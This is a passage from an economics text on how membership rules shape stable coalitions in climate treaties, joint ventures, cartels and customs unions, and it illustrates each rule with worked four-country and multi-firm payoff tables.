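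Leakage can also have the opposite effect. The same paper reports a simple empirical model of negotiations among Japan, North America, the European Union, Russia with Eastern Europe, and China with India. Without leakage, three of these five regions form a stable coalition. With leakage of 1 percent for Japan, 7 percent for North America and the EU, and 15 percent for the other two, no coalition is stable. Raising Japan's figure to 5 percent makes a coalition of four stable, and also raising the EU's to 15 percent makes a coalition of all five stable. According to Carraro, leakage reduces what a small coalition can achieve but also makes staying outside a large one less attractive. Such small changes move the result from no coalition to all five regions, which suggests that the exact sizes are unreliable.

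When identical countries decide simultaneously, it is left open which of them join, but the order of moves can determine this when they decide in turn. Suppose the four countries decide in turn whether to sign a single treaty. Each decides once, anticipates the later decisions, and signs if indifferent. The first country refuses because it knows the other three will then sign. It gets 9.5 and they get 5.5 each. The coalition still has three members, but now the first country free-rides.

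Countries' expectations can reverse the advantage of exclusive membership. *International Games on Climate Change Control* (Carraro and Moriconi, 1998) finds that the size of a climate coalition depends partly on what each country expects to happen after it joins or leaves. If countries expect the others to stay where they are, as these games usually assume, a member of {4} leaves whether membership is open or exclusive.

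Open and exclusive membership lead to different outcomes if countries look further ahead. Under open membership, if a country left {4}, one of the other three would gain by joining it, and the first country could not refuse. It would end up in {2,2} with a payoff of 6, less than the 8 it gets by staying, so it would stay and full cooperation would hold. Under exclusive membership, it could turn the newcomer away and keep its 9.5, so it would leave. The right to refuse therefore protects {3,1} but also makes it profitable to break up {4}. The argument that refusal removes no stable outcomes does not apply here, because it assumes that countries consider only the immediate result of their own move.

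Open membership looks better here than in the earlier comparison, with a total of 32 against 26, but the result comes from one small example in which countries leave one at a time. Carraro concluded in 1998 that if countries are far-sighted, the best realistic outcome is several regional climate agreements. Theorists have defined stability in such games in several ways, and Carraro points out that these definitions lead to different coalition structures.

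## Unanimity rules and what happens when a member leaves

Even if members control entry, they cannot stop a country from leaving {4} and raising its payoff from 8 to 9.5. A unanimity rule may prevent this, depending on what the countries must unanimously agree on.

### What unanimity can mean

"Unanimity" covers four membership rules. Under unanimous admission, every current member must approve a newcomer. Under unanimous formation, a coalition forms only if every country proposed for it agrees. Under dissolution on exit, a single departure breaks the coalition up into lone countries. Under consent to exit, a member may leave only if all the others agree.

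Unanimous voting on policy is different from a unanimity rule for membership. Most environmental treaties require unanimity for new decisions, yet almost all let any country join. A veto over policy gives a member influence over what the club does, but it doesn't stop other members from leaving.

The table shows what a country in the four-country example gets if it refuses to take part in {4} or tries to leave it.

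| Rule | When it applies | Payoff of the country that refuses or tries to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous admission | A country wants to enter | 9.5, because members cannot stop an exit |
| Unanimous formation | Countries are negotiating a new coalition | 9.5 if the other three then form a trio, 3.5 if they stay alone |
| Dissolution on exit | A member leaves | 3.5 |
| Consent to exit | A member wants to leave | 8, because the others refuse |
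| Unanimous policy votes | Members set their joint policy | 9.5, because members cannot stop an exit |

### Dissolution on exit

In Hart and Kurz's gamma model, as in their delta model, countries submit lists of partners. The gamma model is stricter because a coalition forms only if every country on a list submits that same list.

*Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2005) gives an example with six countries. Countries 1 and 2 each list 1 and 2, while country 3 lists 1, 2 and 3. Countries 4 and 5 each list 4, 5 and 6, but country 6 lists only itself. Countries 1 and 2 form a pair, and country 3 stays alone because it is not on their list. Countries 4 and 5 each stay alone, although their lists match, because country 6 has not agreed. In the delta model, they would form a pair without country 6.

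Under the stricter test, a coalition forms only if everyone on its list agrees, so it dissolves when a member leaves. If one member switches to a list with only its own name, the others' lists still include that member. Their list no longer has everyone's agreement, so they end up alone too.

The next table shows how this changes the payoff from leaving in the example.

| Coalition structure | Payoff of a coalition member | After leaving, if its partners stay together | After leaving, if its partners split up |
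|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 8 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| {3,1} | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| {2,2} | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| {2,1,1} | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For a pair, the exit rule makes no difference, because only one partner remains. For larger coalitions it turns a gain or a tie into a loss. When a coalition of k countries breaks up, its total restraint falls from k² to k, and each member's own cost falls from k²/2 to 1/2. The leaver's gain is therefore

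−(k² − k) + (k² − 1)/2 = −(k − 1)²/2.

If a coalition dissolves when a member leaves, the leaver loses in every coalition of two or more. The loss is 2 in a coalition of three, 4.5 in a coalition of four and 40.5 in a coalition of ten. If the remaining members stay together instead, a member of a coalition of ten gains 31.5 by leaving. Dissolution on exit therefore removes the limit of three members, and coalitions of any size are internally stable.

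The rule allows full cooperation but doesn't ensure it. If only one country at a time can change its list, all five structures are stable, including the one in which every country is alone, because no country can create a coalition by itself. If groups of countries can change their lists together, {2,2}, {2,1,1} and {1,1,1,1} are no longer stable, since all four countries would gain by moving to {4}. That leaves {4} and {3,1}. The trio in {3,1} would also like to move to {4}, but the outsider won't agree because it already gets 9.5, the highest payoff in the example.

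Finus and Rundshagen prove a general version of this result for identical countries whose best level of restraint does not depend on what others do. When groups can move together, the stable structures are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones, where no other structure would make one country better off without making another worse off. Full cooperation is always stable, but the number of other stable structures tends to grow with the number of countries. With twelve countries and the payoffs used here, {12}, {11,1}, {10,2}, {9,3} and {8,3,1} are all stable.

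An international organization could help countries settle on {4}, even if it had no power to enforce anything. {3,1} comes in four versions, one for each possible outsider, so the four countries face five stable outcomes. If all five are equally likely, each country expects

(8 + 9.5 + 3 × 5.5)/5 = 6.8.

Every country would then accept a recommendation to form {4} and get 8 for certain. Finus and Rundshagen suggest that this may help explain why bodies such as the UN Environment Programme take part in preparing almost every environmental treaty. But the recommendation has to come early, because a country that already expected to be the outsider would turn it down.

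### When countries negotiate in turn

In the gamma model all countries submit their lists at once. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, has them negotiate one after another:

1. The first country in a fixed order proposes a coalition that includes itself.
2. The other proposed members accept or refuse in turn.
3. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal.
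4. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the negotiations. They can neither quit the coalition later nor admit anyone else.
5. The first of the remaining countries makes a new proposal, and this continues until every country is in a coalition or has chosen to be alone.

Delay does not reduce payoffs, but countries that never reach an agreement get zero. A coalition forms only if all its proposed members agree, but the game has no rule that dissolves a coalition when a member leaves. A refusal blocks only the current proposal, and the other countries can still form a coalition without the country that refused.

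If the countries are identical, the game usually reduces to a simpler one in which each proposer picks only the size of its group. Bloch shows that this simplification is valid when groups that form earlier get higher payoffs than groups that form later, a condition taken from Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra. No country then gains by refusing a proposal and waiting. The condition holds in the example because the smaller groups form first and their members get more.

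The first country compares four options, anticipating what the others will do next.

| Size of the group the first country picks | What the others do | Result | First country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other three form a trio | {3,1} | 9.5 |
| 2 | The other two form a pair | {2,2} | 6 |
| 3 | The last country is alone | {3,1} | 5.5 |
| 4 | Nobody is left | {4} | 8 |

The first country therefore stays alone, and the result is {3,1}. It can do this safely because its decision is final. The other three know it will never join, so the best they can do is cooperate without it.

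This outcome depends on a tie. Once the first country has opted out, the second gets 5.5 whether it proposes a trio or opts out too, because the last two would form a pair if it opted out. Finus and Rundshagen assume that an indifferent country proposes the larger coalition. If the second country opted out instead, the first would get only 5.5 by staying alone, so it would propose {4} and get 8.

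With more countries, full cooperation comes and goes. The table uses the same payoffs and again assumes that ties go to the larger coalition.

| Number of countries | Result | First country's payoff | Its payoff if all cooperated | Sum of payoffs | Sum if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {3,1} | 9.5 | 8 | 26 | 32 |
| 5 | {5} | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 6 | {5,1} | 25.5 | 18 | 93 | 108 |
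| 7 | {5,2} | 27 | 24.5 | 136.5 | 171.5 |
| 8 | {8} | 32 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

A country gains by opting out only if enough of the others will still cooperate. With five countries, the four left behind would split into {3,1}, as in the four-country game, so the first country would get 10.5 by opting out, less than the 12.5 it gets from full cooperation. With six countries, the five left behind would all cooperate, and the first country would get 25.5. With seven, the first country would get 26.5 alone, because the remaining six would form {5,1}, but 27 if it formed a pair, because the remaining five would all cooperate.

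The exact numbers of countries that lead to full cooperation depend on the rule for ties and on how costs rise. Under the rule used in the table, the smallest such numbers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. With the opposite rule for ties, Finus and Rundshagen find that full cooperation occurs with four and seven countries but not with three, five or six. If costs rise exponentially, it also occurs with four and seven but not with five or eight. In all these cases, full cooperation occurs at some numbers of countries and not at others.

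Even so, binding commitments raise the total payoff considerably. With seven countries, it is 136.5, compared with 105.5 for the best stable structure under exclusive membership and 97.5 under open membership. Each member of the coalition of five would gain by leaving, but Bloch's rules forbid it.

Bloch finds a similar pattern in price cartels when he applies the game to identical firms facing a linear demand curve. The first firms opt out, and the rest then form a cartel. With ten firms, one opts out and nine form the cartel.

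Ray and Vohra reached a related conclusion in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001). They found that when players can decline to enter an agreement, they may split into several coalitions and supply too little of a public good, even with complete information and binding agreements. Undersupply therefore doesn't require hidden information or a lack of enforceable contracts, which economists often blame for it.

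Bloch's game gives the first country a lot of power by making its refusal irreversible. In practice, once {3,1} had formed, the trio could offer the outsider money to join. Moving to {4} would raise total payoffs from 26 to 32, enough to give the outsider 10 and each of the others about 7.3, so all four would gain. If countries expect such a deal, holding out becomes even more attractive, and several may try it at once. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, discusses the economist Eric Maskin's point that without commitment the negotiations become a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the others to cooperate without joining them.

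Another difficulty arises when countries differ. In Bloch's three-player example, A most wants to join B, B most wants to join C, and C most wants to join A. If players respond only to the current proposal and the coalitions already formed, the game has no equilibrium.

Finus and Rundshagen conclude from comparing the two games that a short period in which all countries must decide together may produce better treaties, because negotiating in turn lets countries commit to staying out. In the four-country example, a country that doesn't know its place in the order expects a payoff of 6.5 from Bloch's game. It would prefer to negotiate simultaneously if an international organization could then steer everyone to {4}.

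### Whether the others would really break up

Dissolution on exit supports full cooperation only if a country that is thinking of leaving believes that the others will split up. If one country leaves {4}, the other three get 5.5 each if they stay together and 3.5 each if they separate, so they would stay together unless something forced them to split up. The potential leaver can work this out and expect a payoff of 9.5.

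The problem gets worse as the coalition grows. When one member leaves a coalition of k countries, each of the others loses (k − 2)²/2 if they split up. In a coalition of ten, each of the nine remaining members loses 32. The threat of splitting up would deter a country from leaving a large coalition, but carrying it out also causes large losses for the remaining members.

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens made the same assumption in an influential argument for full cooperation. They proposed the gamma-core in the 1990s, in work on pollution. A division of the gains from full cooperation belongs to the gamma-core if no group of countries could get more in total by leaving, assuming that every country outside the group would then act alone. In the example, a country that leaves by itself expects 3.5, a pair expects 8 in total and a trio expects 16.5. An equal division of the 32 units gives these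 groups 8, 16 and 24, so none of them would leave.

The gamma-core also contains very unequal divisions, in which one country could receive as much as 15.5 and the others 5.5 each. Transfers could therefore give a potential holdout more than the 9.5 it would get outside the trio. But the four countries cannot all receive even 9.5, because that would require 38 units and there are only 32.

Finus objected in 2008 that the gamma-core assumes a very strong punishment. The remaining countries could instead keep acting in their joint interest, as the three in the example would. Finus also argued that a theory that usually predicts full cooperation can't explain much about why real cooperation is so difficult. Tulkens (2014) considers the gamma-core and internal stability compatible. They do test different things, because internal stability covers only departures by a single country and assumes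 that its partners stay together.

### Ways to make the threat credible

Chander replies that the remaining countries can benefit from splitting up if doing so reopens the negotiations. In each round of this game, every player announces whether it will cooperate. Those who say yes form a coalition, then decide whether to put it into effect or dissolve it. If everyone ends up alone, another round follows. Suppose three countries in the example say yes and the fourth says no. If the three go ahead, they get 5.5 each. They do better to dissolve the coalition if they expect the fourth country to join in the next round, which would give them 8 each. The fourth country then gains nothing by holding out. Chander works this out for three players and extends the argument to more.

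The model assumes that countries lose nothing by waiting, which, as Chander acknowledges, is untrue of climate talks. But the argument would still hold if waiting caused a moderate loss. If payoffs arrive every year and each round takes a year, each of the three countries gives up 2 in the first year to gain 2.5 in every later year.

The three countries' expectations about the fourth matter more. If they think it will keep refusing every year, dissolving the coalition only loses them 2 a year, and they do better to go ahead as a trio. The fourth country gets 9.5 if they do, so it has a strong motive to appear stubborn. Chander's result therefore shows that the threat can be credible when everyone already expects full cooperation in the end, but it is less helpful for explaining how countries would come to expect that.

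The remaining countries might also break up only partly, because further members leave in their own interest. Suppose five countries cooperate and each gets 12.5. If one leaves and the other four stay together, the leaver gets 16.5. But each of the four then gets 9 and could get 10.5 by leaving too. After that second exit, the three remaining members have no reason to leave. A country that foresees this expects only 10.5 from leaving the five-country coalition, so it stays.

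In this case, no country has to harm itself to punish a leaver. With four countries, however, the same foresight doesn't prevent an exit, because the remaining three would stay together and the leaver would get its 9.5. A larger agreement can therefore be more stable than a slightly smaller one if one exit would lead to others. The same reasoning supports full cooperation among eight countries, where a leaver would expect the coalition to shrink to five and its own payoff to fall from 32 to 27.5.

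Sareh Vosooghi and co-authors study farsighted countries in a model that combines the economy and the climate and lets countries differ in certain ways. They find much larger coalitions than the usual tests of internal and external stability allow, and the resulting treaties survive renegotiation. The result holds only if governments correctly predict a whole chain of later decisions.

Countries can also write the threat into the treaty. Under a minimum participation clause, no obligations apply until a stated number of countries have joined. If the four countries set the number at four, a country that refuses to sign keeps the treaty from taking effect and gets 3.5. If they set it at three and one country stays out, the treaty needs all three signatories. A signatory's payoff would fall from 5.5 to 3.5 if it backed out, so {3,1} no longer depends on how indifferent countries behave.

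*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), by Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, examines how countries choose this number. In its game, countries first agree on the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally set their policies. In equilibrium, some of the countries form a coalition that just meets the minimum, which keeps its members from leaving. Even countries that don't intend to sign agree to the clause. The example suggests why, since an outsider gets 9.5 if a clause secures the trio and only 3.5 if nobody cooperates.

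A minimum participation clause has two weaknesses as a substitute for dissolution on exit. Suppose the minimum is four and only three countries sign. Each of the three would gain 2 by lowering the minimum to three, so a holdout may expect them to amend the clause. The clause therefore deters refusal to sign only if it is difficult to amend. It also applies only when the treaty enters into force, so to deter later departures, the treaty would have to suspend its obligations whenever membership fell below the minimum.

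### When members need consent to leave

If members can veto a departure, they don't need threats to keep a partner from leaving. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2014) study this rule in *Contractually Stable Alliances*, where firms form alliances to cut their production costs. A firm can change alliances only if it wants to move, its new partners want to accept it and its old partners agree to release it. Groups of firms can also move together on the same terms. An arrangement is contractually stable if no such move would get all the required consent.

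Mauleon and colleagues compare three exit rules that firms use in practice. Some contracts let a firm leave only if a board of all the partners agrees unanimously. Others let it leave if it pays damages, which the model represents as payments that win over the old partners. The rest let a firm leave after a period of notice if the exit suits the larger party. The model represents these with majority consent, meaning that more than half of the old alliance must gain from the move.

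The table gives results for eight identical firms. A higher score means a higher profit, and the first score is for a member of the larger alliance.

| Alliances | Score of each firm | Stable if all partners must consent? | Stable if leavers may pay their partners? | Stable if a majority must consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {8} | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| {7,1} | 55 and 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| {6,2} | 56 and 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
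| {5,3} | 53 and 35 | Yes | No | No |
| {4,4} | 46 | No | No | No |

In {8}, six of the firms would like to drop the other two and raise their own scores from 50 to 56. The other two would fall to 20, so they veto the change if all must consent. Under majority consent, the six can make the change without them. Mauleon and colleagues find no stable arrangement under majority consent when there are eight or more firms.

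The arrangement {5,3} is no longer stable when firms can pay each other. Two of the three firms in the smaller alliance can move to the larger one, which raises each mover's score from 35 to 55 and lowers their former partner's from 35 to 1. The movers gain 40 in total, so they can compensate the partner for its loss of 34. The five firms they join also gain, from 53 to 55 each. Allowing payments removes the least efficient of the stable arrangements and keeps the most efficient, {8}. For the same eight firms, Bloch's sequential game gives {6,2}.

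These firms lose when their rivals form alliances, unlike the countries in the pollution example. If consent to exit applied to the four countries and groups could move together, {4} and {3,1} would be stable, the same two structures as with dissolution on exit. A country that wants to leave {4} needs the agreement of three partners whose payoffs would each fall from 8 to 5.5. Its gain of 1.5 is too small to compensate them for their total loss of 7.5.

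Even majority consent would protect {4}, since three of the four members would object. Mauleon and colleagues expect majority consent to protect price cartels too. Where outsiders gain, the firms or countries that want to leave tend to be a minority, and the remaining majority can stop them. In cost-cutting alliances, however, a majority often wants to remove a few partners.

A rule requiring consent to leave does not bind countries that never join, such as the outsider in {3,1}. The rule also needs enforcement. A firm that leaves its partners may have to pay damages, but no court can force a state to keep cutting its emissions, so among states a veto over exit may be little more than a promise to stay. A country may also be more reluctant to join if it needs its partners' permission to leave. The model leaves out this possibility because its firms know all the payoffs in advance.

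### Which rules make agreements more stable

In 2003, Finus and Rundshagen compared two open and four exclusive membership rules for countries that could differ from one another in any way. They found that stability is higher under exclusive than open membership and increases with the degree of unanimity needed to form a coalition. In their 2009 article, they report the same ranking for games in which outsiders benefit from coalitions.

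The four-country example shows what "more stable" means in such comparisons. The table lists the stable structures under three of the rules discussed so far, first when only one country can move at a time and then when groups can move together.

| Rule | Stable when one country moves | Stable when groups move |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership with several coalitions | {2,2} | None |
| Partner lists, continuation after exit | {3,1}, {2,2}, {2,1,1}, {1,1,1,1} | {3,1} |
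| Partner lists, dissolution on exit | All five | {4}, {3,1} |

Each row of the table after the first includes all the stable structures from the row above and at least one more. A more demanding rule makes any given agreement easier to sustain, including the poor ones. When one country moves at a time, the sum of payoffs is 24 under open membership, while with dissolution on exit it can be anything from 14, when every country is alone, to 32. Whether countries are better off under the more demanding rule depends on which stable structure they reach, which the ranking does not determine.

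In a game that Finus and Rundshagen call the H-game, a departure has wider effects than in the gamma model. As Finus describes it, every coalition breaks up, including those the leaver never belonged to. A country that left one pair in {2,2} would then also break up the other pair and get 3.5, instead of the 5.5 it gets in the gamma model. The credibility problem is worse in the H-game, because countries that have lost no partner would have to give up an agreement that still benefits them. *A Non-cooperative Foundation of Core-Stability in Positive Externality NTU-Coalition Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2003) compares the stable structures in this game with those in Hart and Kurz's models.

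Whether the threat of dissolution deters a member from leaving also depends on the direction of the externality. In the pollution example, a leaver suffers when its former partners split up, because they then pollute more. If outsiders instead lose from a coalition, as when rivals pool their technology, a leaver benefits when its former partners separate. Leaving is then more attractive if the coalition dissolves than if the remaining members stay together.

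## When outsiders lose from a coalition and members want to keep it small

In the pollution example, the country outside the trio stays out by choice, and the members of a single treaty would not turn it away. By contrast, firms outside a technology-sharing group fall behind as the group grows. They would like to join, but the members may not want them.

Yi's *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997) is organised around whether coalitions help or hurt outsiders. The same firms can form either kind, since a price cartel benefits the firms outside it, while cooperation to cut production costs lets members undersell outsiders. Bloch's *Coalitions and Networks in Industrial Organization* (2002) describes cartels and cost-cutting alliances as two extreme forms of cooperation and finds that the size of cost-cutting alliances depends on the membership rule.

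### A joint venture among four firms

Yi's *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* provides the clearest model of a coalition that hurts outsiders. In the model, each firm owns one unit of a productive asset, such as a network of cash machines or a body of technical knowledge. Members of a joint venture share their assets, so each member's production costs fall as the venture grows. They still compete for customers and cannot use the venture to fix prices.

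Suppose there are four firms and the price is P = a − X, where X is their total output. A firm in a venture of k members has a unit cost of c₀ − k, and a lone firm counts as a venture of one. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its own profit, given what the others produce. With n firms, a member of a venture of size k then produces

[a − c₀ + (n + 1)k − S]/(n + 1),

where S is the sum of the squares of all the venture sizes. Its profit is the square of its output. The table sets a − c₀ = 20.

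| Ventures | Profit of each venture member | Profit of each lone firm | Total output | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 23.04 | none alone | 19.2 | 92.16 |
| {3,1} | 25 | 9 | 18 | 84 |
| {2,2} | 19.36 | none alone | 17.6 | 77.44 |
| {2,1,1} | 23.04 | 14.44 | 17.2 | 74.96 |
| {1,1,1,1} | no venture | 17.64 | 16.8 | 70.56 |

A lone firm's profit falls from 17.64 to 14.44 when two others form a venture, and to 9 when a third joins them. In the pollution example, the lone country's payoff rose at both steps.

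The outsider in {3,1} would raise its profit from 9 to 23.04 by joining, but the members refuse because each member's profit would fall from 25 to 23.04. The newcomer would gain access to three other firms' assets, which would cut its unit cost by 3, while each existing member would gain access to only one more firm's assets, which would cut its unit cost by 1. In this example, a firm's output rises by 0.8 for each reduction of 1 in its own unit cost and falls by 0.2 for each reduction of 1 in a rival's. A member's own saving would therefore add 0.8 to its output, while the other two members' savings would subtract 0.4 and the newcomer's would subtract 0.6. The member would sell 0.2 fewer units and earn 0.2 less on each unit.

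More generally, when a lone firm becomes the k-th member, each existing member's output changes by

(n + 3 − 2k)/(n + 1).

With four firms, this is positive for the third member and negative for the fourth. Members therefore expand the venture to three and stop.

Exclusion hurts customers, because the price is 1.2 higher under {3,1} than under {4}. The sum of customers' gains and firms' profits is 11 percent lower under {3,1}. In a smaller market, with a − c₀ = 6, Yi puts the loss at 21.5 percent.

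### Open entry brings every firm in

If anyone may join, the outsider joins the trio and the result is {4}. Yi proves this for any number of identical firms and for a wide range of demand and cost conditions. The proof uses the last of three properties of the firms' profits:

- When ventures merge, the profits of firms outside the merger fall.
- Members of a venture gain when it merges with others that are at least as large.
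- A firm gains by leaving its venture for another that is at least as large.

Whenever there are two or more ventures, a member of the smallest can therefore gain by moving to a larger one. If one venture contains every firm, there is no larger one to join, and no firm wants to leave it to be alone. This reverses the pattern in the pollution example, where a member of the trio gained by joining the lone country. It also reverses the ranking that Yi and Shin found for research with high spillovers, where exclusive membership led to more concentrated coalitions.

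The right to refuse applicants does not itself break up a venture that already includes everyone. If firms in {4} can leave only one at a time, none will, because leaving would cut a firm's profit from 23.04 to 9. With admission votes, {4} and {3,1} are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on whether the venture starts with everyone or grows one member at a time. But {4} is stable only if members cannot expel each other, because three of them would gain by expelling the fourth or, equivalently, by leaving together to found a new venture without it.

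Open entry may not produce a stable arrangement when firms differ. Belleflamme gives a four-firm case in which each additional venture member lowers the firms' unit costs by 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively. If all four cooperate, the firm that benefits least prefers to leave. Leaving raises its own unit cost by 3 but raises its three rivals' unit costs by a total of 14, so it gains overall. The other three stay together. If the second firm's cost fell by 2 per member instead of 3, it would want to leave too, and no arrangement would be stable. No firm in either case is kept out against its will.

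### How large an exclusive venture becomes

In 1995, Bloch applied the sequential unanimity game described earlier to joint ventures. With linear demand and costs, as in the example, the firms form two ventures of unequal size. If all n firms stay in the market, the larger venture has (3n + 1)/4 members, rounded to the nearest whole number. The sizes are {3,1} with four firms, {5,1} with six, {6,2} with eight and {9,3} with twelve.

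These ventures can be larger than the formula for admitting a lone firm would suggest, because the firms left out can form a rival venture, and admitting one of them weakens it. With eight firms, a venture of five would refuse a sixth firm that was otherwise alone. But in the earlier scores, members of the larger group earn most in {6,2}, so they want a sixth partner but not a seventh.

The venture's size also depends on how quickly additional assets reduce costs. With ten firms, the linear case gives {8,2}. If unit cost is inversely proportional to the venture's size, each new asset saves less than the one before. Members of a large venture then gain little from another partner, and Yi's formula gives {6,3,1}. If savings grow exponentially with size, another asset is worth so much that the venture admits all ten firms, even though no rule requires it to.

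Members also have less reason to refuse firms that do not compete closely with them. Bloch's 1995 model includes a measure of how much a rival's output lowers a firm's price, relative to the effect of the firm's own output. The measure is 1 when the products are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the four-firm example, the trio would admit the fourth firm if the measure were below two thirds. With ten firms, a venture of nine would admit the tenth only if the measure were below two ninths.

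### Why an entry fee may not end exclusion

An outsider that gains so much from joining could offer to pay the members to admit it. In {3,1}, its entry would lower the three members' combined payoff by 5.88 and raise its own by 14.04. Any fee between those amounts would leave all four better off.

With six firms and the same market, no fee would be acceptable to both sides. Moving from {5,1} to {6} would cost the five members 16.8 in total, but the newcomer would gain only 13.8. The excluded firm produces so little in {5,1} that giving it cheaper technology would save almost nothing on its existing output, but its entry would increase total output and lower the price every firm receives. Customers would gain about 31, far more than the firms would lose, but they are not part of the negotiation. Under open membership, the sixth firm would join without any payment.

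Yi therefore argues that requiring a venture to admit any firm that wants to join can increase total welfare, even when firms are free to pay one another. The main objection is that firms have less reason to develop assets if latecomers can use them. Yi's model takes the assets as given, so it cannot be used to compare the lost investment with the benefit of wider access. An entry fee could compensate the early investors, but in a large venture they would have an incentive to charge more than they had invested, because a high fee also keeps rivals out.

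Both arguments appeared in a credit card dispute. Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, complained that the Visa joint venture had harmed it by refusing it membership. Visa replied that its rules protected its past investment in the network and that admitting Dean Witter would reduce competition between the two cards. A district court decided for Dean Witter, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because it thought Visa lacked the market power to do substantial harm. Carlton and Salop, who studied the case, objected that the court had considered the market power of Visa's individual members instead of their collective power to exclude.

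Governments can also press rival groups to merge. In 1993, three research ventures were each competing to have the US Federal Communications Commission adopt its system for high-definition television. The commission strongly urged them to join forces, and they formed the "Grand Alliance", which the commission said could combine the best parts of each system.

### Leaving for good

Members can keep a coalition small by refusing new entrants or by leaving a larger coalition to form their own. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, model negotiations that begin with everyone in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own coalition. Members of a coalition can bind one another to a joint plan, but they cannot make agreements with outsiders. Coalitions can split further but never merge again.

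Before leaving, a group has to predict any further splits among its own members and among the players it leaves behind. An agreement survives if no group can gain by leaving once these splits are taken into account. Unlike in the gamma-core, the players left behind separate only if they want to.

In the joint-venture example, three firms can leave {4} and raise their profits from 23.04 to 25 each. None of them would gain by leaving the new venture, since a firm that left alone would get 14.44 and two that left together would get 23.04 each. The fourth firm cannot prevent the split, and the four firms cannot prevent it by dividing their profits differently. However they share the total of 92.16, some three of them together receive at most 69.12, and those three could get 75 by leaving.

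The four countries also end up in {3,1}, but in that example the lone country is the one that leaves. The table compares the outcomes in the two examples, resolving ties as before.

| Rule | Pollution treaty, where outsiders gain | Joint venture, where outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership with several coalitions | {2,2} | {4} |
| Bloch's sequential unanimity game | {3,1} | {3,1} |
| Binding agreements, starting from {4} | {3,1} | {3,1} |

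The same structure can therefore arise from free-riding or from exclusion. We can tell which by comparing payoffs, because the lone country in the pollution example earns more than the members, while the lone firm in the joint venture earns less. Paying the country to join makes sense, whereas the firm would be willing to pay the members to let it in.

Full cooperation can return as the number of players grows. In Ray and Vohra's model of a public good, it occurs only at certain numbers of players, which generally become sparser as the numbers get larger. At other numbers, one group supplies the good and the remaining players free-ride. As with the five countries discussed earlier, a player can safely leave a coalition only if the remaining members will stay together.

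When outsiders gain from a coalition, as they do when a cartel restricts output, the membership rules strongly affect whether all firms can form one cartel. With linear demand and identical firms, Yi found in 1997 that open membership rules out a cartel of all firms when there are three or more. Bloch's sequential game rules it out from six firms onwards. Ray and Vohra calculated outcomes for up to nine firms and found that a cartel of all firms fails with five to eight firms but can survive with nine.

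### Customs unions

Countries in a customs union trade freely with one another and charge a common tariff on imports from everyone else. *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition* (Yi, 1996) finds that forming such unions makes their members better off as a group and leaves the countries outside worse off. Outsiders therefore want to join, as the excluded firm does in a joint venture.

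Yi compares "open regionalism", under which any country may join a union, with "unanimous regionalism", under which all existing members must agree. When countries are identical, open regionalism leads to a single union of the whole world, and so to global free trade. Unanimous regionalism typically does not, because members of a large union do better by keeping some countries out. Exclusion improves their terms of trade, the price of their exports relative to their imports. Loke explains that under open regionalism, members who fear losing such advantages cannot reject outsiders.

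The result depends on the common tariff. In a free-trade area, each member sets its own tariffs on imports from outside, and countries outside the area can gain from its formation. Global free trade may then fail under open membership too, because some countries prefer to stay out. Which membership rule works better therefore depends on whether a particular coalition helps or harms the countries outside it, rather than on whether it is a trade bloc or a climate treaty.

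World trade rules may encourage exclusive blocs. Zissimos and Vines (2000), in *Is the WTO's Article XXIV a Free Trade Barrier?*, treat the formation of trade blocs as a game with negative externalities. They argue that Article XXIV, which contains the World Trade Organization's rules on such blocs, undermines trade liberalization among all countries.

### Restraint combined with a private benefit

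Under some agreements, members do something that benefits everyone and in return receive something that outsiders cannot have. For example, countries might cut emissions together and share clean technology only with one another. The four-country example can model such a club if each of its k members receives an extra benefit v(k). The values of v used here are invented for illustration. There is only one club, and outsiders get the cleaner air but not the extra benefit.

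Without the private benefit, a country gains 1.5 by leaving {4}, so no country gains by leaving once v(4) reaches 1.5. But members of a trio will admit the fourth country only if they do not lose by it. Its entry brings each of them 2.5 from the public good, so they refuse if v(3) exceeds v(4) by more than 2.5.

| v(3) | v(4) | Member's payoff in {3,1} | Outsider's payoff in {3,1} | Payoff of each country in {4} | Result with open membership | Result if members may refuse |
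|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 9 | {3,1} | {3,1} |
| 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11 | {4} | {4} |
| 7 | 4 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 12 | {4} | {3,1} |

In the top row, the private benefit is too small to attract the fourth country. In the middle row, it is large enough, and members welcome the newcomer because sharing takes nothing away from them. In the bottom row, the fourth country would raise its payoff from 9.5 to 12 by joining, but each member's payoff would fall from 12.5 to 12. The members refuse to admit it, so total restraint is 10 instead of 16.

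Members refuse the fourth country in the bottom row because each of them gets less of the benefit when more countries have it. The benefit could be a competitive lead over outsiders, or scarce equipment that members have to divide among themselves. If it were safety information that is just as useful when four countries have it as when three do, members would not have this reason to refuse the fourth, even if they could withhold the information.

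In the bottom row, a fee could bring the fourth country in. The members lose 1.5 in total and the newcomer gains 2.5, so a payment of 2 would benefit everyone. If v(3) were 7.5 instead of 7, the members would lose 3 in total and no fee would be enough. They might still offer limited access. The fourth country would join for a private benefit of only 1.5, and with v(3) at 7 the others would agree as long as they each kept at least 4.5.

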